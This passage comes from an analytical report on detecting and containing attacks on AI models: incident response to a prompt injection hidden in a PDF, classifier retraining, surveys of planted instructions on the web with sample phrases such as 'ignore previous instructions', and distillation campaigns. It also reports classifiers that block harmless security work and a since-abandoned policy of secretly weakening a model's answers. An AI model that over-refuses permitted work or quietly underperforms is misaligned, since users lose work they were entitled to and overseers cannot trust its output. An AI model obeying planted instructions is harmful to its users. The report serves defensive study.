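| Revoke credentials | Seconds to minutes | Yes, with new credentials | Every job that uses them stops | Software in clear cases, otherwise an analyst |
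| Suspend the account | Minutes to hours | Yes, but not the lost work | An innocent customer locked out | Usually an analyst |
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes to hours | Yes, often slowly | Every user loses it | A senior person named in advance |

The right response also depends on who the attacker is. Suspending the account can stop a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks. But after an indirect prompt injection, suspension would lock out the victim, and the planted text would still affect everyone else who received it.

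Some providers have a milder alternative to stopping the reply. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, describes how classifiers reroute suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks. A user whose harmless request sets off the classifier gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

Software can reasonably act alone when the harm would come before a person could step in and a mistake would only briefly inconvenience one user. Holding back an email meets both conditions. Withdrawing a feature automatically would affect everyone, and it might let an attacker shut the assistant down by sending a batch of suspicious emails.

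The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, makes an incident commander accountable for the decision to take a model offline. The commander consults the legal team, and engineers then carry out the decision. Microsoft recommends automating other steps, such as revoking an agent's credentials, in playbooks, because analysts are slower and less consistent when they improvise. A playbook can still require a person's approval before a drastic step.

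### One alert from first score to closure

In the office-assistant example, a PDF attachment carried instructions that made the assistant try to send the user's mail to an unknown address. Suppose the outgoing detector gives a 4% probability that the message is an attack, or odds of about 0.042. A successful theft would cost the company $10,000. Wrongly holding a message costs $10, so the software should hold it if the odds exceed 10/10,000, or 0.001. Wrongly revoking the assistant's access to the mailbox costs $500 in interrupted work, so the threshold for that is 0.05. The software therefore holds the message but doesn't revoke access.

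It then asks the user whether they meant to send the message, and the user says no. If 95% of users would say no to a hijacked message and 2% would mistakenly say no to one they had requested, this answer has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. The odds of a hijack rise to about 2 to 1, and the software revokes the access.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:14:05 | The software holds the message, logs the event and asks the user to confirm |
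| 09:14:40 | The user says no, and the software ends the session and revokes access |
| 09:26 | An analyst opens the alert and finds the instructions in the PDF |
| 09:40 | The analyst saves copies of the PDF, the logs and the assistant's memory, then finds the PDF in six other mailboxes |
| 10:05 | The incident commander has an engineer switch off attachment reading for all staff |
| 10:30 | The logs show that two other assistants read the PDF but sent nothing, and the analyst quarantines every copy |
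| 13:00 | The team releases a signature for the planted text and extends the incoming scan to attachments, then restores attachment reading and the user's access |
| The next Monday | The team reviews what happened and adds the PDF to its red-team tests |
| Two weeks later | A retrained classifier completes its shadow deployment, and the commander closes the incident |

The analyst makes copies before removing anything because a step such as clearing the assistant's memory could destroy evidence of how the attack worked. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making these copies before containment. The software has to hold a message before the copies are made, but holding it destroys nothing.

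At 10:30 the analyst is checking whether anyone accessed sensitive data or shared it outside the organisation, one of the severity questions the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests. If another assistant had sent its user's mail, the company might also have had a legal duty to report a breach.

The confirmation request works only if users read it. If the software asks about every unfamiliar address, many users will probably start clicking "yes" out of habit, much as the operators Axelsson describes stop trusting alarms that are usually false.

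### What responders need before an attack

The analyst in the example can trace the attack quickly because the logs link the user's request, the PDF and the attempted email. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the time, the user or program responsible, the full prompt and reply, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. A shared session identifier connects these records across systems. Without it, the analyst might have records of the PDF and the email but no proof that the PDF led to the email.

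Ordinary web logs can miss an attack on an AI tool. In a hypothetical scenario from Microsoft (2026), a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, and the link to the article contains instructions after a # sign. Browsers do not send that part of a link to the website, so the site's logs would not contain the instructions. The tool, however, copies the whole link into its prompt. No data is stolen, but the analyst gets a slanted summary, and investigators would need a record of the full prompt to find out why. Microsoft uses the scenario to present its own security products, but the scenario does not show how well they work.

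Investigators also need the original reply, because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. If they don't know which model and system prompt were in use, they may mistake the effect of a software update for an attack.

To undo an attack, operators need a clean version of the system to return to. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping secure backups of models and of the databases that assistants search, and regularly testing whether staff can restore them. Developers who train on users' conversations also have to track which ones went into the training data, or they may retrain the restored model on the same poisoned data.

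How long to keep the logs depends partly on how long an attack might go unnoticed. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a company that discovers someone has been exploiting its AI assistant for three weeks. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, it cannot reconstruct the first week of the attack.

Analysts may want a language model to summarise thousands of log entries, but the entries can contain the attacker's instructions, which might manipulate the model. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running such tools in an isolated environment.

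### From a new attack to a new detector

The signature released at 13:00 recognises the text in that PDF, but an attacker could evade it by rewording the text. For a more lasting defence, the team has to collect examples, generate variants, retrain a classifier, check it for false alarms and release it gradually.

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the technology company Cisco does this. Every night, software collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports from the previous 24 hours. It gives each reported attack a priority from 0 to 5:

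P = (T + 0.5 × M + S + 0.5 × E) / 3

An attack's score depends on the priority of the attack technique (T), the priority of the affected models (M), the credibility of the source (S) and how easy the attack is to implement (E). An attack with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4 scores 3.7, but it would score 4.7 if S were 5. Research preprints get a low credibility score, so a serious attack that first appears in one could wait longer for attention.

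Analysts review the high-scoring reports and write a signature for any attack with a recognisable pattern. The team runs the new signature against all the prompts in its database to see what else it would block. It then tests the full system and releases the signature to customers gradually. Older versions stay available, so the team can reverse a bad release immediately.

Retrained classifiers take days to weeks to release because their behaviour can change in unexpected ways. Cisco compares the new version with the old one on stored prompts, runs it in shadow deployment, and moves customers over in stages. Accurate labels are essential here. If 1% of the examples labelled harmless are really attacks, a perfect detector will seem to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the test can't show whether a detector meets a target of 0.1%.

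Swanda and colleagues say that use in production has validated the system, but they report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or response times. Their paper is therefore useful as a design, but evidence that such a cycle can work has to come from elsewhere.

In an early experiment reported in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with a classifier that screened prompts. Another language model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, each imitating the example but asking for something different. The researchers used these variants to compare five defences, then attacked the models with new prompts from the same strategies and with altered versions of the strategies.

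Retraining the classifier worked best, cutting successful attacks by an average of 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered versions. Much of this reduction came from training on the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained on the single examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants. Signatures written by a language model also reduced successful attacks from the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but did noticeably worse on the altered ones. These results support Cisco's practice of using signatures as a stopgap while a classifier is in training.

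Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably made the classifier look better than it would on unfamiliar traffic. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the retrained classifier. The experiment also assumed that the provider would recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response works poorly as the only defence where one harmful answer can do great damage, because the first attack succeeds before anyone can learn from it.

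Google follows a similar cycle for the assistant in its office software. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google can respond to an urgent attack by changing settings, for instance to require user confirmation or forbid certain sequences of tool calls. Google then retrains, holding back some of the generated variants for testing, and runs simulated attacks with and without the new defence. Gavish gives no success rates.

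A team that receives many reports of attacks must decide which to fix first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes ranking jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scheme that scores these qualities from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, capability gain limits the overall rating, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools adds little danger. The Forum is still collecting comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

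### Blocking legitimate users

Security researchers often need to do what attackers do, such as finding a flaw in a program and proving that someone could exploit it. A detector that judges only the request therefore has little information to tell the two groups apart. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* that when Claude Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". PiunikaWeb (2026) describes how one flagged message in an earlier Claude conversation could cause later, harmless ones to fail, forcing researchers to start again.

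Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only low-risk material. Matt Suiche, a security researcher who had his own complaints about Fable 5, told Franceschi-Bicchierai that it was better to start strict and relax the limits later.

The margin protects less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model. It trained a new classifier against the technique and restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. Yet every other model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one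 exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. Blocking that output therefore hindered programmers but denied attackers very little. The margin is justified by the more dangerous requests beyond it, for which weaker models are not a substitute.

Providers also offer verified researchers looser limits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
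|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

An independent researcher who writes exploits therefore cannot get the tier meant for that work, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, requires individuals to pass an identity check, have a paid plan and use a hardware security key. Existing members have until 1 October 2026 to meet the last two requirements. These requirements make it harder to misuse a stolen account, but they can exclude the wrong people. A researcher already in Anthropic's programme reports in *"Trusted Access for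 Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that they could not join OpenAI's programme and had no way to appeal. One complaint is not evidence of how common such failures are, but it shows why these programmes need an appeals process.

Users also need to know when a detector has acted. Fortune (2026) reports that, after a backlash from researchers and developers, Anthropic abandoned a policy of secretly limiting Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer without being told may rely on it, and has no reason to report a false alarm. Telling users also gives attackers feedback they can use to refine a jailbreak. A provider can limit this feedback by announcing the block without revealing the detector's score or the words that triggered it.

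### Logging and privacy

The records an analyst uses to trace an attack can also contain medical questions, legal advice and trade secrets. A complete log of the office assistant's activity contains much of the mailbox, so a thief who gets into the log can read those emails without tricking the assistant.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring prompts and replies for its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days, even for customers whose agreements otherwise allowed no retention. Anthropic said it would record each time a person accessed the data in a log that reviewers could not alter, and would delete the data after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. These rules limit who can read the conversations, but a hospital or bank may not be allowed to let an outside company store them at all.

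Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that, after businesses objected to the requirement, Anthropic announced plans to let eligible organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. It plans to phase this in from autumn 2026. OpenAI has announced a system that would monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and replies. Under either arrangement, software still processes the conversations, so customers have to trust the provider's programs even if its employees cannot read the text.

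Some detection methods need very little stored text. The cumulative-sum test keeps one running total per account, which is enough to notice a slow attack but not to establish what the attacker obtained. An operator could keep these totals for months and full conversations for 30 days, keeping a conversation longer only if a detector flags it. This policy would cover the Cloud Security Alliance's three-week attack. It would not help an investigator trace a backdoor planted through a conversation six months earlier if no detector had flagged that conversation.

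## Observations of the open web and of live traffic

Experiments test detectors on attacks that researchers have chosen. To find out what attackers try in practice, researchers have searched the public web for planted instructions, and AI companies have studied the requests that reach their own services. Web pages and live requests are not labelled as attacks or harmless, so observers can directly count only the attacks they recognise.

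### Two searches of the public web

Common Crawl archives a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of this archive for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google then used its language model Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These later steps were necessary because most matches came from harmless material such as research papers and security blogs.

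Many of the instructions were pranks, such as telling AI readers to change their tone. Some site owners asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries, and others asked them to recommend the owner's business over its competitors. One owner tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files on a user's computer, but these were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

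Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise is hard to interpret. If the cases were independent, a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. They may not be independent, because one site owner can copy the same text onto hundreds of pages.

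Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, and found 27,860 matches for their list of phrases. After review, they accepted 12,075 of these as real instructions to an AI system, so the phrase search had a precision of about 43%.

Precision was lower in the pages themselves. Of the 12,075 instructions, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser does not display. The researchers counted every match in a header as real, because the phrases on their list have no normal use there. Outside the headers, about 6,700 of 22,500 matches were real, a precision of 30%.

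The 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, a base rate of about 8 pages per million. The search also matched 10,674 pages that contained no real instruction. It therefore falsely flagged about 0.0009% of all harmless pages, a rate roughly a hundred times lower than the 0.1% of the example detector in the mathematics section. But more than half of the pages it flagged were false alarms, because pages with real instructions are so rare.

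The base rate for a particular assistant could be much higher or lower than 8 per million. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions less often on the 10,000 most popular sites and more often on less popular ones, especially those ranked between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Some kinds of site, including job listings and shops, had higher rates even among popular sites. An assistant that compares prices at small online shops will probably encounter more planted instructions than one that reads large banks' websites.

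The number of pages is also a poor measure of how many people are planting instructions. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts (separate web servers or site addresses). One template, which asks for a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 220 instructions, or 2%, were in comments and other user posts.

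### What the instructions were for

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instructions they found through Censys and Shodan, search engines for servers connected to the internet. They then sorted all 15,387 instructions by purpose. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so it can be counted in more than one row.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
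| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were for the model to produce nonsense, such as a long series of random numbers. A site owner who wants to stop automated programs from collecting the site's content may regard this as self-defence. But if an AI office assistant follows such an instruction while looking up a price, it returns random numbers to the user, which has the same effect as an attack.

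Attempts to steal data were very rare. The phrase searches produced 31,206 matches, and an analyst looking only for these attempts would have had to check about 2,400 matches for each one. The small number of attempts fits Google's finding that few people were using the public web for serious theft. It is much weaker evidence about planted emails, which let an attacker choose the victim.

The instructions were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. A defender could write signatures for all 54 in a few days. But the researchers found these instructions by searching for known phrases, which favours repetitive wording. The search would miss attackers who avoid those phrases, so the 54 signatures might catch a much smaller share of all such instructions on the web.

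More of the instructions were hidden from human readers than shared any one purpose. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Another 18% were in ordinary page elements but hidden by their styling, for example by making the text too small to read or the same colour as its background. The researchers confirmed that a person could see only 236 of the 15,387 instructions.

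A detector could compare the text a model receives with the text a person would see. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisible text as a sign of an attack, but they did not measure how many harmless pages this would flag. Harmless pages can also contain invisible text, such as hidden menus, programmers' notes and descriptions for search engines, so invisibility is probably more useful in combination with other evidence.

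A list of known bad pages would soon be out of date. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone, some because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed. Many other instructions had lasted, as earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive showed. Of the pages archived a year before the October snapshot, 66% already contained a planted instruction, as did 93% of those archived three months before it.

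The researchers started from pages that contained an instruction in October 2025 and looked backwards, so they never included pages whose owners had removed an instruction before then. These percentages therefore do not measure growth, although they seem to show a rapid rise.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. People read every answer.

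| Form of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models were the most vulnerable on plain text, obeying 8% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models.

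Converting a page to plain text removes the evidence that a passage was hidden. In the HTML, a model can detect that an instruction is in a comment or styled to be invisible. In plain text, the same instruction looks like any other sentence in the article. A developer who wants shorter inputs could remove the hidden passages before converting the page.

The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because those forms are much longer, and some trials failed when the page exceeded the length the model could accept. In the trials that did not fail, models obeyed about 1.4% of the time on HTML, still well below the figure for plain text. The true gap may be smaller, because small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the most likely to obey.

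Closed-source models such as GPT pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of trials, while small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

At the base rate above, an assistant reading randomly chosen pages as plain text would encounter planted instructions on about eight pages per million. If it obeyed 3.9% of them, as in these trials, it would be manipulated roughly once every three million pages, and the usual result would be a spoiled summary. This estimate is rough because the trials used each distinct instruction once, while a few templates dominate the real web. The trials also gave the models no tools, so they do not show how often an agent would go on to take a harmful action.

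### Why a web search cannot give a detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many hostile pages the search missed. Both studies examined a page further only if it contained at least one of the listed phrases, so the language model and the human reviewers could remove false alarms but could not recover missed attacks.

A researcher could examine a random sample of the unmatched pages, but the sample would have to be enormous. If the search by Khodayari and colleagues missed as many pages as it found, a random million of the remaining pages would contain only about eight missed ones. A million pages is too many for a team to read by hand. A language model could read them, but even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 harmless pages and miss some of the eight.

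Estimating a search's detection rate takes less work if it is compared with a second, independent search. Suppose one search finds 1,000 hostile pages in a snapshot, another finds 500, and 250 pages are in both sets. The first search found half of the pages that the second found, so its detection rate is about 50%, and the snapshot probably contains about 2,000 hostile pages. The calculation assumes that pages missed by one search are no more likely than other pages to be missed by the other. Two searches that both rely on phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss the same pages, and the estimated detection rate would be too high.

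Some attacks are not in the archive. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, including most social media, which Google is leaving to a separate study. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. The search by Khodayari and colleagues could not read text inside images and was likely to miss instructions in languages other than English. Their figure of 8 pages per million is therefore a minimum for the web as a whole.

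### Running a detector on live traffic

A company that operates an AI system can study requests that outsiders cannot see. Before a detector takes effect, the company can also run it in a shadow deployment to count how many people it would interrupt.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their shadow deployment of the probe and classifier from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its flag rate was 0.05%. Whether that is a large improvement depends on which earlier figure it is compared with.

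| System | Share of live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| 2025 design, as first published | 0.38% |
| 2025 design, in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% |

The new system interrupts users between seven and eight times less often than the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues published in 2025, but only about a third less often than the 0.073% rate for the older design in the 2026 table. The 0.073% comes from a version of the older design that Anthropic built for the comparison, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It is the fairer baseline because the 0.38% reflects different classifiers, settings and traffic.

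The table also shows that the final system flags more traffic than either of the two systems before it, including about 39% more than the cascade. Anthropic accepted this because the final system needs much less computation and may resist attacks better. The claim that each generation has interrupted fewer users than the last is therefore true only up to the cascade.

The exchange classifier had the same 0.1% target flag rate on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but flagged only 0.038% of live traffic. A company that relied on WildChat alone would have expected more than twice as many interruptions as its users would have had.

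At 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be interrupted about once every 100 days, and at 0.38%, about once every 13 days. These are averages over all users. Because the probe tends to flag harmless scientific requests, a biologist may be interrupted far more often than an accountant.

A flag rate measures this burden on users, and gives almost no information about missed attacks. It combines true and false alarms:

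flag rate = (base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The example service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them hostile. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags a day. If the detector catches every attack, 400 of the flags are false alarms, and if it catches none, all 500 are. The false-alarm rate must therefore be between 0.04% and 0.05%, but the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

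To estimate how many attacks a detector misses, an operator has to examine exchanges that it did not flag. In the earlier example, only one unflagged exchange in 200,000 was hostile, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing a hostile one. Reviewers can improve their chances by focusing on exchanges that scored just below the threshold, but they will still miss an attack that the detector confidently rated as harmless. The operator can also mix known attacks into the traffic and see how many the detector flags, but this, like a laboratory test, only measures detection of known attacks.

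A shadow deployment also cannot show how people respond to being blocked. An innocent user may rephrase a refused question several times, which can raise the number of flags, while an attacker may learn from the refusals and find wording that triggers fewer flags. The operator therefore has to keep measuring after the detector goes live.

### Linking requests and accounts

Some misuse is visible only when a provider combines evidence from several places. Asking for an official's email address is ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Gemini to collect email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent fraudulent messages to all the accounts it had looked up. Linking the requests to those messages gives much stronger evidence of bad intent than the requests alone.

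Providers also try to work out which accounts have the same operator. They can compare payment cards, network addresses, technical details of requests, the wording of prompts and the times when accounts are active. Any single match may be a coincidence, but several weak matches can add up to strong evidence when their likelihood ratios are combined.

Suppose the odds that two randomly chosen accounts have the same operator are 1 to 1,000,000. Two accounts are found to share a payment card, which is 20,000 times as common among pairs with the same operator as among unrelated pairs. They also use the same unusual prompt template, with a likelihood ratio of 100, and start and stop work at the same moments, with a ratio of 10. Multiplying the three ratios gives 20,000,000, which raises the odds to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

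The multiplication is valid only if the matches are independent. If one program runs on a fixed schedule and always sends the same template, the template and the timing may be a single piece of evidence. A common operator also doesn't prove an attack, since a company's employees may share a payment card, a template and working hours, so the provider still has to establish what the accounts are doing.

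### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Large groups of linked accounts are often involved in distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without permission by sending a model many thousands of questions and collecting the answers as training data. Unlike the attacks described earlier that recover a model's internal numbers, this copies what the model can do without needing to see how it is built.

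Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of such attacks on Claude. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts also broke its regional restrictions.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
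|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata traced to researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

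Individual prompts were hard to recognize as part of an attack. In an example based on real prompts, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as many paying customers might. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

The figures in the February report give an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If each request gave only the weakest signal considered in the mathematics section, the cumulative-sum test would need about 1,400 requests, so it would miss a typical account unless the provider pooled that account's requests with those of at least two others.

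The operators can make their accounts harder to link. According to Anthropic, companies buy access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that a provider closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The operators can also switch targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

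Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relies partly on Bloomberg's coverage, summarises Anthropic's allegations about copying. Anthropic says Moonshot's activity came to more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, nearly seven times the February figure. The increase may reflect more copying, better detection or both.

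The new allegations also describe a method that is harder to detect. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own and used the exchanges for training. Moonshot reportedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and passed on nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Real customers also ask varied questions, so their requests would largely lack the repetitive wording that exposed the earlier campaigns.

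Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, describes two cruder warning signs in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on an interview with CNBC. An account may send thousands of requests where a normal one would send a few dozen, or a very large number of new accounts may appear at once. An operator with enough accounts can avoid the first sign by spreading requests across them, and can avoid the second by opening accounts gradually. Klein says the practice is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

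Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, of which Google normally shows users only a summary. The prompts included an instruction to keep the reasoning in the user's language, and their range suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed groups it tracks.

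OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, the company told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

Providers are well placed to count suspicious requests, because the requests pass through their systems. Outsiders can't easily check providers' conclusions about who sent the requests, since most of the evidence is private. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's publication as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it also argues for US export controls on advanced chips in its February report. The three companies in the table and Alibaba, which Anthropic has accused separately, did not respond to CNBC's questions, according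 to Adevărul.

The threat reports also cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical. Neither its February report nor Google's account of the Gemini campaign includes the number of legitimate customers the detectors wrongly flagged. This matters because some legitimate work closely resembles copying. A university comparing models, for example, may send thousands of similar questions in a few hours.

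### Measuring whether the defences work

A provider that detects copying can close the accounts, require stronger proof of identity or make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the copiers had used most often, and shared technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's defences can reduce the performance of a model trained on the answers. If such a defence also makes the answers worse for ordinary use, a customer flagged by mistake may pay for poor answers without knowing why.

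Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90–99%. A 90% cut to the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July would leave 2.3 million. A 99% cut would leave 230,000, which is still more than the whole DeepSeek campaign in the February report.

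The estimate also depends on how well Anthropic can recognise copying. If some operators have switched to methods that look like normal use, the count leaves out their traffic and the defence appears more successful than it is. The same problem affects any provider that measures the effect of its countermeasures with its own detector. Independent evidence could come from other companies, which might see the same operators move to their services, or from signs of Claude's style in models that competitors release later.

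### Decoys

Investigators can more easily separate hostile traffic from harmless traffic if they set up a decoy server, or honeypot, that ordinary users have no reason to contact. The honeypot can imitate an AI model that a company has carelessly left open to the internet. Its operator records who connects, what they ask the model to do and whether they try to reach other machines through it.

Some visitors to a decoy are not attackers. Censys and Shodan find servers by scanning internet addresses, so they would probably contact a decoy. An operator who counted every connection as an attack would greatly exaggerate the danger. A visitor trying a stolen password or using the model to look for other systems is much better evidence of an attack.

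Some website owners already use decoys to detect AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 planted instructions, on 41 pages across 18 hosts, that worked as honeypots, for example by telling an AI reader to contact a particular outside address. When an agent does so, the owner learns that it has read the page and obeyed. Another 2,499 instructions asked AI readers to do things such as include a certain phrase in their replies, so that the owner of a forum or sign-up form could recognise automated entries. Agents that ignore such instructions go undetected, so the number that respond is a minimum count of AI visitors.

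Decoys are also better at revealing how attackers work than how many there are. A decoy at a random address mostly attracts people who search the internet for any open server. It rarely attracts someone who has chosen a particular company and plans to send its staff a planted email.

For that kind of attack, a company can place the decoy inside its own systems. It could put an email containing a fake access key in an office assistant's mailbox and set up the matching service to raise an alarm whenever anyone tries the key. No employee has a reason to use it, so nearly every alarm would be worth investigating, even if attacks are rare. But a thief who copies the mailbox without trying the key would not set off the alarm.

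## Incident reports: how attacks were noticed and contained

Incident reports can show what happens inside an organisation during an attack, including who noticed first, how long it took and what people did next. Counts of planted web pages and suspicious requests leave this out. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare: a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, a spying campaign run through Claude Code, a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and two attacks on people who use coding assistants.

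### EchoLeak: a flaw found before any known attack

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using material from the user's connected Microsoft services, much like the office assistant in the example. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak data it had access to, without the user clicking anything. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

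SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw and users did not need to do anything. Because there was no known attack, time to detection cannot be measured. The fix was finished about four months after the researchers' report, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during that time. Microsoft's assurance depends on how well it could recognise such an attack afterwards. An investigator would have to connect an ordinary-looking email with a later web request that carried the stolen data.

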